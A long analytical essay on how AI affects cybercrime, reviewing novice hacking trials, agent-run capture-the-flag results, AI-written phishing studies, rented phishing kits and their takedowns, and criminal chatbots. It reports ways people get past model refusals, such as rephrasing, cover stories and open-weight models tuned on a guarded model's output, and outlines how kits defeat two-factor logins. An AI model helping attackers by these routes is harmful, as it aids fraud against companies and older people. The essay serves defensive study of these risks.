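Help at the start doesn't add up to many finished attacks, because the chances at each step multiply. Take a chain of ten steps and a novice with a 50% chance at each one. The novice finishes about once in a thousand attempts. If AI raises the chance to 80% at every step, which is a huge improvement, the novice still fails nine times in ten. Someone with a 95% chance at each step finishes 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and real steps differ in difficulty.)

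### What refusals cost the participants

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those, or one in five AI users, had to ask again at least three times. If the AI group had about 78 members, these shares come to roughly 39 and 16 people. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals made participants less efficient.

That is mild friction. If a follow-up takes five minutes, three would take 15 minutes of the eight hours participants had. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, the extra time $E(r)$ would then be minutes, while their worked example of a good safeguard needs weeks. But the trial covers only refusals, since bans and identity checks take longer to have an effect. It also compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show how much more people would have achieved with a model that never refused. And the participants had already set the day aside, whereas a novice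 at home with a vague plan can give up after the first refusal, so a trial like this probably understates how many people refusals stop.

Refusals also went mostly to people with little experience of using AI on security problems in a 24-hour university contest. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 of the 95 participants and logged their conversations with an assistant that ran on Claude models. The inexperienced users made up about half of the group, but their logs contained 91% of the refusals and similar blocks. One of them asked outright for a target's social security number. More experienced users described the technical problem in detail and seldom had trouble with refusals. AI agents that worked on the same challenges by themselves seldom had trouble either.

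This supports the assumption in the economics above that $s$, the cost of getting around a safeguard, falls with skill. But the skill needed may be modest, since much of it is knowing how to phrase a request, which a novice can learn or copy. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, also found that models seldom refuse novices who ask for an attack in small, harmless-looking steps, and that the resulting code takes novices somewhat further than the internet alone.

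### The same challenges with an AI agent

RAND's trial was out of date by the time it appeared in May 2026. A month later, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer, reads the output and chooses the next command itself. With the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than 20 dollars. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking.

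Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do things that technical people could not do with 2025 chatbots. They have in mind the "script kiddie", an attacker who runs code that other people wrote. Such an attacker used to need a program written by a skilled programmer even to exploit a well-known flaw. An agent can now write that program on demand, so the novice no longer has to find a kit.

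Sperisen and colleagues' summary of the retest mentions no refusals, and the only reason it gives for a person stepping in is to deal with processes that had hung. It doesn't state whether RAND's account had the usual restrictions. If it did, Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent any of the solutions. If RAND was exempt, the retest shows what the models can do, but not what an ordinary user could get them to do. Capture-the-flag challenges are also common classroom exercises, so a model has good reason to help with them. A model might respond differently to the same request aimed at a named company, though Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes an unskilled attacker who got into 14 companies with such requests.

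The low cost is slightly less impressive because on one occasion a model found traces that a different model had left on the target and built on them, which saved it time and money. At least one run therefore had an easier start than the human participants did. Sperisen and colleagues warn that a company that only half cleans up after one break-in may be making the next one cheaper.

The models were newer than in the trial, and an agent had replaced the chatbot. The university contest helps to separate the effects of these two changes, because Tang and colleagues also ran the Claude models from their chat assistant inside four autonomous agents. The best combination, a commercial security agent with Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about 95 dollars in fees. So an agent could beat most of the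 people who had the same models to talk to. The same agent scored only 1,100 points with the weaker Haiku 3.5, so the model mattered as well as the agent.

Judging from the logs, people seem to have done worse than the agent because they were slow to pass commands and results between the model and the computer, and many left out details the model needed. Before the contest, most participants said they preferred to understand a suggested command before running it, but the median user ran it and pasted back the result within 23 seconds, and users turned down fewer than 1% of suggestions.

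Given the retest results, safeguards against novices matter more than they did in 2025. Chatbots rarely got a novice to the end of an attack then, so refusals prevented few attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If an agent can complete the attack, a refusal may be the only thing that prevents it. But the novice's $A$, the value of using the guarded model, has also risen. A novice who expects a working break-in has more reason to rephrase the request five times, open another account or look for an open-weight agent than one who expects a few useful hints.

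### Levelling and multiplying

Economists who study AI at work ask whether it narrows or widens the gap between weak and strong workers. A tool is *skill-levelling* if weak performers gain more from it than strong ones, and *skill-multiplying* if the strong gain more. This matters for safeguards because a levelling tool mostly adds new attackers, whom companies can deter more easily than the existing crews and state-backed groups that a multiplying tool makes more dangerous.

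Outside security, most early experiments found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a call-centre study in which AI raised productivity by 15% on average but improved novices' rate of resolving problems by 36%. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites an experiment in which consultants whose initial performance was in the lower half improved by about 43% and the rest by 17%. Weaker workers gain more because the model supplies abilities that stronger workers already have.

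The pattern is less reliable when a task has no obvious method. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that gaps between novices and skilled people shrank in some studies of complex tasks but persisted or grew in others, especially where the work was ambiguous and required judgement. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats using AI well as a separate skill that determines who benefits.

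Hacking involves both routine work, such as scanning a network, and judgment, such as deciding which of forty or so results are worth investigating. In the university contest, 64% of the people who knew little about security but had experience with AI reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one challenge. This is weak evidence that knowing how to use AI can substitute for knowing how to hack, because the groups were tiny and the "AI experts" had some security practice too. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI.

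### The Hack The Box contest

A much larger contest took place on 20–23 November 2025 on the platform of Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. Of the teams that tried at least one of the contest's 36 challenges, 958 were human-only and 120 used AI agents under human supervision. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the company's briefing for heads of corporate security, reports that 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one challenge, compared with about 73% of the AI teams.

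With AI, experienced teams gained more in speed, while weaker teams gained more in the number of challenges solved. The table gives the AI teams' results as multiples of the human-only teams' results.

| Teams compared | Challenges solved | Speed on solved challenges |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

This evidence suggests that AI narrows the gap between novices and skilled people in what they can do, but widens the gap in how fast they do it. This is plausible because a strong team could solve most of the challenges without AI, so AI could add few new solutions, but the team could work faster with it because they knew which of the agent's ideas to drop. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

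AI may have slowed the weakest teams. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Tang and colleagues saw the same thing in their contest, where the weakest teams kept giving the entire challenge back to the model, hoping for a lucky answer. This worked 13% of the time, about half the usual success rate for novices.

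Accounts of the contest disagree about average speed. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved anything, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower. One possible explanation is that Hack The Box used the median time for each challenge, which a few very long runs affect much less than they affect a plain average. The overall speed figure is too uncertain to rely on.

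Ratios can mislead here too. AI teams solved 42.6% of the "very easy" challenges and human-only teams solved 19.1%. On the "easy" challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The ratio is higher on the easy challenges (3.4 against 2.2), but the gap is smaller (14.2 percentage points against 23.5). The gap is more useful for counting potential attackers, because it shows how many more attempts succeed. The ratio also shrinks among top teams partly because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If strong human-only teams solve 60%, AI teams can solve at most 1.67 times as many.

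A bigger problem is that teams chose whether to register as AI or human-only, so the two groups probably differed from the start. Building a working agent for a contest takes some competence and commitment, while many of the human-only teams may have signed up on a whim, and more than half of them solved nothing. Some of the 3.2-fold advantage may therefore come from differences between the teams. RAND's trial is far smaller but doesn't have this flaw, because it assigned AI access at random.

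The "elite" teams are those that did well in the contest, whatever their earlier experience, so a mediocre team with an excellent agent would count as elite. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, the elite AI group had only six teams, and the fourfold speed advantage depends on them.

Hack The Box has a commercial interest in finding that AI helps but needs skilled people. It advises security chiefs to give their staff AI and train them to use it, and it sells such training. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the company would probably have emphasized human expertise whatever they were.

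Other security companies reported something similar half a year later, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). They had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models with strong hacking abilities. Palo Alto Networks used them to find 75 flaws in its products, compared with the usual five to ten a month, but about 30% of what the models flagged was wrong at first. The firms consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. However, they were looking for unknown flaws in well-tested software, which is far harder than the break-ins in RAND's challenges. Palo Alto's product chief, Lee Klarich, also doubted that attackers would need as long to learn the tools, since exploiting software is already what they do.

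### When the agent does the whole task

All of this assumes that the person contributes something. In the ten-step chain, a chatbot that raised the novice's chance at each step to 80% still left him far behind the expert, who managed 95%. An agent that can do each step by itself with a 97% chance of success finishes the chain 74% of the time, whoever started it. Expertise then no longer helps, and an expert may lower the odds by insisting on doing some steps himself. A modest improvement at each step is enough to turn near-certain failure into probable success, which may explain why RAND's two studies had such different results although they were only months apart.

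Attackers can then make up for a lack of skill by spending more on AI use. AISI tested seven models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer, and results kept improving as the models processed more text. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical knowledge to get the improvement. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o (2024) to 9.8 with Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Opus 4.6 had got through all of RAND's challenges, but it completed less than a third of this longer attack on an average run. Newer models went much further within months, and the best runs reached full control of the simulated network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

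Human skill still helped on a few challenges in the university contest. The commercial agent had failed on five challenges, and it solved two of them when its developers gave it occasional hints. In one case the agent was wasting its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display, until a person told it to read the code instead. With those two solutions it would have won outright. An expert can easily give three such hints, but a novice who doesn't see what has gone wrong can't, so professional crews keep an advantage on hard targets. Each new generation of models needs this help in fewer places, though, and crews may already have lost their advantage on easy targets.

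### What the tests leave out

A capture-the-flag target always has a way in, because somebody built it to have one. A real attacker can spend a day on a system whose owner has repaired every known flaw. The flag also settles whether the attack worked, so a model's false claims cost little. With a real target, a novice who believes every confident report of success may waste weeks. (An attacker can at least check a claimed flaw by trying it, which a company's own security staff often can't do safely on a working system.)

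These tests also have no active defenders. AISI's simulations start after the attacker has gained a foothold, and the simulated networks lack some of the security a real company would have. Lohn's attackers run a 5% risk of detection with each attempt, so a break-in that needs 20 attempts would go unnoticed only 36% of the time. In a contest, being detected has no consequences. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders for this reason, and point out that AI may also be helping defenders, which their own retest couldn't measure.

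In one study on a real network, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professionals and several AI agents searched for weaknesses in a university's network of about 8,000 machines. A new agent called ARTEMIS found nine genuine flaws and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of it cost 18 dollars an hour, compared with 60 for a person. But it raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs that need a mouse. Existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the people. The professionals were doing authorised work, so even in this trial nobody had to avoid detection.

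RAND's trial was also short. Its participants had eight hours, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Eight hours may be too short for a novice to learn enough to become dangerous, and RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because of AI.

The participants did not have to make money, pick a victim worth attacking, recruit a money mule or negotiate a ransom, and they did not risk prison. In Herley's view, breaking in was often the easy part. A novice whose AI agent breaks into a thousand badly defended companies still has no obvious way to earn money from that access, though it would be enough for somebody who only wants to cause damage.

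## Phishing messages and phishing kits

Phishers avoid most of the technical work that RAND's participants failed at. They persuade someone to hand over a login or send money, and they can rent the tools they need. Microsoft counted about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026.

A phisher who wants logins has six jobs to do, and AI and rented kits help with different ones.

| Job | What a rented kit covers | What AI can add |
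|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Little | Looks up each person on the web |
| Writing the message (the *lure*) | Ready-made templates | Fluent text, with a different version for each recipient |
| Hosting a fake login page | All of it | Little, for anyone who has a kit |
| Getting past the second login factor | Most of it | Little |
| Delivering the mail | Some of it, though many renters use a separate sending service | Rewording, to get past filters that look for known text |
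| Cashing out | Traditionally nothing | Reads stolen mailboxes to find out who handles payments |

### What a kit does for its renter

Many accounts ask for a code from the owner's phone as well as a password. This second factor would stop most amateurs, because a stolen password alone won't open the account. Tycoon 2FA, a phishing kit that appeared in 2023, got around this by relaying everything between the victim and the real login page. The victim logs in normally, code included, and the kit copies the *session cookie*, a small piece of data that tells a website the browser is already logged in. The attacker can then use the cookie to get into the account without the password or the code.

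EvilTokens, a kit that appeared in February 2026, abuses Microsoft's sign-in method for devices without a proper keyboard, such as televisions and printers. Owners of these devices sign in by typing a short code into a browser on another device. EvilTokens requests a code, shows it to the victim under a pretext such as an expiring password, and opens Microsoft's genuine page. When the victim pastes the code there, they approve the attacker's login. The standard advice to check the web address doesn't help because the address is real.

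Criminals call this business *phishing-as-a-service*. Prices for Tycoon 2FA started at about 120 dollars, according to Cloudflare's *Threat brief* (2026), and its sellers dealt with customers over private Telegram channels. EvilTokens cost 1,500 dollars to start and 500 a month after that. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) lists what renters got for the money, including 44 email themes, hosting on services that the target's security staff already trust, and video tutorials. A renter needs little more than the ability to follow a tutorial and pay in cryptocurrency.

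Some sellers of phishing kits write little of the software themselves. BigBear 2.0, which researchers from the security company CloudSEK got into in June 2026, is a rebadged version of a free toolkit, and its operator rented it to at least five others. According to IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026), its login pages disable hardware security keys so that victims fall back on a weaker login method that the attackers can intercept. A company that hands out keys but still accepts the weaker method therefore gets less protection than it probably thinks.

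EvilTokens also used AI after the break-in, to read the stolen mailbox and work out who in the company could move money. Microsoft counted more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, or roughly 1.2 each, which suggests that renters wrote to many companies and decided afterwards which were worth pursuing. Herley's attacker had to guess from outside who was a viable target and wasted effort on wrong guesses, whereas an EvilTokens renter could break in first and then use a model to pick out the viable targets.

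### Whether AI lures work

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails that a program tailored to each recipient without human help. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups of about 25. A program built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned into an email. Of the people who got these emails, 54% clicked the link. The click rate was also 54% for an email written by human experts, 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and edited, and 12% for a reworked ordinary spam email.

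The program's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Doing the same research and writing by hand took about 34 minutes per person, while the program cost about four cents to run.

The 2024 trial's results were a big change from the year before. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT-4's emails had click rates of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for expert emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a newer version of the 2024 trial, gives the same click rates as the original, so the results still describe models from 2024.

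But the tie between AI and experts is limited evidence that AI matches expert skill. The experts wrote one email, an invitation to apply for research jobs, and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. The groups were also small. With 25 people, a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%.

The trial's estimate of profits is also distorted because it counts half an hour of expert work for every recipient, although the experts wrote one email for all 25. The estimate assumes that a successful phish earns 136 dollars. If 2.35% of clicks lead to money, a phisher on Russian wages makes 95 dollars an hour with AI and loses 2 dollars an hour by writing as the experts did, after subtracting what an ordinary job would pay. If the half hour is spread over all 25 recipients, the same formula gives the expert about 81 dollars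 an hour. Heiding and colleagues point out that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied group, and AI's advantage ought to be largest there.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on all 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its security training. Their program searched the web for each email address and found information on about half of them. Small open-weight models, running on a single graphics processor, condensed the results into a profile and wrote an email based on it.

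In a study by Czybik and colleagues, personalised AI emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 4.1% for a standard password-reset email and 3.7% for a generic AI email, so AI gave no advantage when everybody received the same text. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) had also found AI and human emails about equally effective, in messages that appeared to come from inside the organisation. Czybik and colleagues also had a senior researcher write emails to 100 people by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Those emails had a click rate of 24.2%.

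The reported gain from AI personalisation, almost threefold, is probably too high. Most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and such people clicked less in general. Among the few hundred recipients of generic emails who did have public information, about 7% clicked on the AI-written version and 5% on the human-written one. The 10% click rate for personalised emails is 1.4 to 2 times as high. However, the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models were small, so a real attacker might do better than 10%.

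The people with the most public information clicked only about half as often as the others. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, which made the emails vaguer. A person could pick the one fact worth mentioning from the same material.

Each AI email costs less than 3 cents, while one written by a person takes seven minutes, which costs 85 cents at the American minimum wage. Dividing by the click rates gives about $0.30 per click for the AI and $3.50 for the person. The AI is therefore the better choice for an attacker with an unlimited supply of addresses. An attacker trying to get into a particular company with 100 employees would do better with emails written by a person, which get more than twice as many clicks from the same list.

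Older people are frequent victims of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on at least one. The study didn't test human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written ones can fool older people but not that they work better. Meta's model did best, with 8 clicks from 91 emails, while GPT got none from 33. At the overall rate of 4.5% per email, however, a set of 33 would get no clicks about one time in five, so this isn't good evidence that GPT writes worse scams.

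| Trial | People | Ordinary phishing | AI-written | Written by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% (one email for all) |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | not tested | 11% (one to three emails each) | not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because students who have signed up for a study and expect its emails will click on far more messages than employees who have just been warned.

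### How much phishing AI already writes

By April 2025, AI had written 51% of spam but only 14% of *business email compromise*, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago analysed malicious emails that Barracuda, a security company, had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. To calibrate their detectors, they counted any flagged email from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a false alarm, since a person had almost certainly written it.

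The difference makes sense if AI mostly saves typing. A spammer needs thousands of versions of the same text to get past filters, while a payment fraudster needs a few good messages, which may be very short. Microsoft found that 82–84% of business email fraud in early 2026 opened with something generic, such as "Are you at your desk?" Writing that doesn't require a language model, and five words give a detector little evidence, so 14% may be an underestimate. AI would help more in the conversation that follows.

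The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers were mainly using AI to evade spam filters and remove typos. That is a modest use of the technology, though the data end in April 2025.

Industry figures since then are higher but inconsistent. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* repeats a figure of 83% of phishing emails with some AI content, which might include emails written by people who used a chatbot only to fix the grammar. SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* puts AI-generated phishing at 1–4% of detected attacks until late 2025, and then at 56% of the attacks that got past filters in December. Part of that jump may come from the change in which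 attacks were counted. AI's share has very likely grown since April 2025, but the size of the increase can't be measured from these figures.

### What a refusal has to go on

Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues asked for a "phishing email", but most complied when they asked for an "email". A good phishing email reads like an ordinary business email. It is criminal because of who sends it and where the link goes, and the model can't see either. A model that refused to write any invitation with a link and a deadline would also turn away legitimate users, such as conference organisers.

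The same models never refused to research the targets. That may matter more than the writing, because the facts about a person seem to be what makes a lure convincing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real phishing emails with ones that three models wrote from people's social media. AI judges rated 75–92% of the AI emails as personalised, against 8.6% of the real ones, and the paper credits the social media material more than the models' fluency. (Nobody received the emails, so this measures personalisation and not success.)

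Refusals differ between companies. Heiding and Lermen tested six models from 2025 with 40 prompts each, some blunt and some with a cover story, such as a university study of phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least often. Each of the other four complied with at least one type of prompt 70% of the time or more, and Meta's assistant wrote a scam email even though it was told that the goal was to scam people for money. But attackers can pick the model that refuses least, so the strictest company's refusals mainly protect its reputation. Claude and GPT still wrote 55 of the emails sent to the older volunteers.

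Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that attackers who run an open-weight model face no refusals and leave no account or log with a provider. Czybik and colleagues' imaginary attacker runs small open-weight models to stay hidden. These models wrote badly structured emails at first, so the researchers trained them on example phishing emails that GPT-4o, a guarded model, wrote for invented people. This took one batch of requests to GPT-4o, and the improved models could then run without further contact with its provider.

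The open models got 10 clicks per 100 emails and the skilled researcher got 24. If a guarded model wrote as well as the researcher and refused every phisher, it would deny attackers 14 clicks per 100 emails. That isn't negligible for personalised phishing, but it requires a refusal that attackers can't get around by adding a cover story or deleting the word "phishing". For generic lures, the open models, the guarded ones and the old templates all do about equally well, so refusals would make little difference.

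An AI company has more evidence of phishing if it looks at whole accounts instead of single emails. An account that asks for profiles of 4,000 strangers, each followed by a friendly message with a gap for a link, stands out, although sales departments do much the same thing. The other jobs in the table also give the company more evidence, since a request to copy Microsoft's login page and relay the victim's codes is hard to mistake for office work. But a kit does that job for 120 dollars, so refusing the request does not hinder attackers who use one.

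Defenders at the receiving end can see the sender's address and the link, but the German university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of the experiment's 3,949 emails. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. The tests included only 18 legitimate emails, however, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would be too high for office use.

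### What happens when somebody shuts a kit down

Even if AI refusals barely affect people who use phishing kits, closing the kits might hinder them. Tycoon 2FA is the best test of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tycoon2FA Phishing Service Resumes Activity Post-Takedown* says the kit was behind 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked in mid-2025, with more than 30 million emails in one month. The 62% must refer to a narrower category, because Microsoft now counts billions of phishing emails a month. In early March 2026 Microsoft, working with Europol and several companies, seized 330 domains that the kit ran on, according to Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026).

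The two main measurements of Tycoon 2FA activity after the takedown disagree. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that activity among the security company's customers fell to a quarter of its usual level on 4 and 5 March, then returned to normal with the same methods. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that Tycoon 2FA emails fell by 15% in March, another 22% in April and 74% in May, to 1.5 million. Together, those falls put May's volume 83% below February's.

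Timing explains part of this, since CrowdStrike was describing the first weeks and most of the fall came two months later. CrowdStrike also counted break-ins it had to clean up, while Microsoft counted emails. Microsoft led the operation and has an interest in its success, but I see no reason to doubt its count. It is less clear how much of the fall the seizure caused. Tycoon 2FA had already dropped from about 23 million emails in November to 9 million in January, before its domains were seized. Microsoft suggests that the holidays and its action against RedVDS, a service many Tycoon 2FA renters used to send their mail, contributed to that earlier drop.

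Some of the lost business probably went to other kits. At the end of 2025, Tycoon 2FA hosted more than three-quarters of the phishing sites that hide behind a CAPTCHA, the "prove you are human" test that also keeps out security scanners. By March its share was 41%, and the number of phishing attacks using CAPTCHAs had more than doubled in a month. Senders who already use several kits can also lose one without much trouble. On 17 March, two weeks after the seizure, one campaign sent 1.5 million messages with attachments that led to pages on Tycoon 2FA, EvilTokens and a third kit called Kratos.

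Tycoon 2FA itself moved to new hosting companies and Russian domains, and Barracuda's researchers still saw it in attacks in June, according to KBI.Media's *Barracuda Networks Publishes its June 2026 Email Threat Radar* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* that another kit, Outsider, produced 700 new phishing pages after a Google-led disruption.

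EvilTokens was shut down in September 2026. The security company SpyCloud contributed data on more than 8,700 compromised accounts to the operation (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *See No EvilTokens*). The authorities seized dozens of websites and arrested two people, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*. If those two ran the service, this shutdown may last longer than earlier ones, because a seller who is still free can replace a seized domain in an afternoon.

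### Mass phishing, personalised phishing and the four tiers

AI changes the economics of personalised phishing much more than those of mass phishing. At 3 cents an email, tailoring the 350 million messages in Herley's spam example would have cost 10.5 million dollars, while the campaign earned 2,800 dollars. If spammers use AI at all, they use it to reword text cheaply. Personalising the emails to the university staff cost roughly 60 to 90 cents per extra click, and a click is worth about 3.20 dollars on Heiding and colleagues' middle assumptions. On their most pessimistic assumptions it is worth 82 cents, so the attacker only about breaks even.

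A chatbot's refusal to write a phishing email can stop a novice who then loses interest. But the refusal is seldom the main obstacle, because the novice also has no fake login page, no way to get past two-factor authentication and nowhere to send mail from. With 120 dollars and an evening of tutorials, the novice can buy and learn to use a phishing kit, and the refusal no longer matters.

AI safeguards do not affect kit users who send mass phishing, because templates are enough for that. Safeguards push those who send personalised phishing to open-weight models or to a kit with built-in AI, whose seller deals with any refusals. Shutting down a kit disrupts its users more than any refusal does, but they can afford to move to another. Four victims a month at 136 dollars each cover the rent of EvilTokens, and evidence from Tycoon 2FA suggests that many users move within weeks.

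Professional crews probably gain most from being able to personalise messages easily. They can build a pipeline like the German one, which Czybik and colleagues call straightforward, and they have people who can use a stolen mailbox to obtain a payment. A refusal delays them only as long as it takes to rephrase a prompt. They would still do well to have a person write the email when the target is a finance director who can approve a million-dollar transfer.

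State-backed groups have even more reason to write phishing messages by hand, because access to a diplomat's inbox easily justifies an hour's work. They also have the most reason to avoid a commercial model that keeps records of whom they asked about. AI lets them target more of the junior staff around the diplomat, whom they would not previously have bothered to research, and an open-weight model is good enough for that.

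## Malware kits, criminal chatbots and what forum users say

Other criminals rent their tools, as phishers do. Most people who spread malware (software written to do harm) or knock websites offline use tools that somebody else built. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace how this happened. In the 1980s, a few fairly skilled enthusiasts wrote their own tools. The web brought in more people in the 1990s, and most of the beginners were script kiddies ("skids"), who ran programs other people had written. Many of these programs were hard to set up, so a side business grew up in helping customers use them. Eventually the sellers found that it paid better to run the tools themselves and charge for access.

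A newcomer today can rent such a service by the month, buy a program outright or get one for free. Developers often sell a script while it works well and give it away once it is no longer very effective. Specialists handle the separate steps of a crime. For example, one group sells access to companies it has broken into, and another rents out networks of infected machines.

Criminals in this underground rarely develop new techniques because they lack the money, skills and organisation for research. They adapt techniques developed by universities, security companies and governments. A model's refusal to write malware therefore makes little difference to the typical kit user, who had no plan to ask for it.

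### What makes buyers adopt an attack

Luca Allodi, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, spent years inside a Russian-language market for attack tools. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) gives it the pseudonym RuMarket. In 2011 anyone could join by registering. In 2013 the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member, and the administrators removed all inactive members. After that they admitted only people who had a trusted member to vouch for them or could show a reputation among Russian hackers. Allodi needed more than six months of activity on neighbouring forums to get back in.

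He found 38 packages for sale that contained exploits, pieces of code that use a particular software flaw to take over a computer.

| Package | Number on sale | Median price (US dollars) | Median age of the flaws when first offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit (three weeks' rent) | 6 | 400 | 294 days |
| Malware with an exploit built in | 6 | 1,250 | 185 days (one flaw, which all six used) |
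| Single exploit | 26 | 3,000 | 75 days |

The renter of an exploit kit only has to send it web traffic. The kit picks out the visitors with vulnerable computers, breaks in and installs the renter's malware. Kits were the cheapest product and used the oldest flaws, yet their adverts drew about ten times as many replies as adverts for other products. Old flaws still worked because so many people don't install updates. Sellers were also in no hurry, typically taking six months to replace an exploit for a given company's software with a newer one.

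Allodi then used data from the security company Symantec to check which of these flaws criminals exploited on a large scale. The odds of large-scale use doubled with each doubling of the replies to an advert and halved with each doubling of the price. A flaw's technical severity helped to predict attacks only among the flaws that were for sale.

The price rule is a correlation from 38 packages in one market, so it may not hold for cheap AI-written exploits. If it did, and AI cut the price of an exploit from 3,000 dollars to 375, those three halvings would raise the odds of large-scale use eightfold. A flaw with a 1% chance of large-scale use would then have a chance of about 7.5%. But exploits also get cheaper as they age, and buyers may have preferred the cheap ones partly because they had seen them work. A fresh exploit at the same price might not sell as well.

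The other obstacle was trust. Exploit kits were popular, but few people sold them because a rental lasts for weeks and customers would only rent from someone with an established name. Allodi cites an earlier argument by Herley and Florêncio that would-be criminals get cheated in most underground markets. A novice is unlikely to get into a market like RuMarket, so he is left with the ones where cheating is common. A chatbot that wrote good malware would be especially valuable to him because he wouldn't have to trust anyone or earn anyone's trust.

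### The criminal chatbots of 2023

Sellers noticed this demand within months of ChatGPT's release and began advertising chatbots that would help with crime. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) covers 212 such services and projects, collected between February and September 2023. Only 14 were commercial services advertised on underground markets, with names like WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkBERT. The others were free projects, many of them on ordinary chatbot-hosting websites.

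The products sold under the 212 names ran on eight language models. BadGPT and XXXGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT used a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with the restrictions removed. None of the sellers had nearly enough resources to train a leading model, so they either got around a company's safeguards or used a model without any, and charged for access through a new interface. In the terms used earlier, they incurred $s$ once and spread it over their subscribers.

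WormGPT cost 109 euros a month and took in more than 28,000 dollars in two months, equivalent to about 230 monthly subscriptions. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but none of the three sellers gave them access. Other customers made the same complaint on the forums. At least some buyers of the best-known criminal chatbots therefore lost their money, as Herley and Florêncio would have expected.

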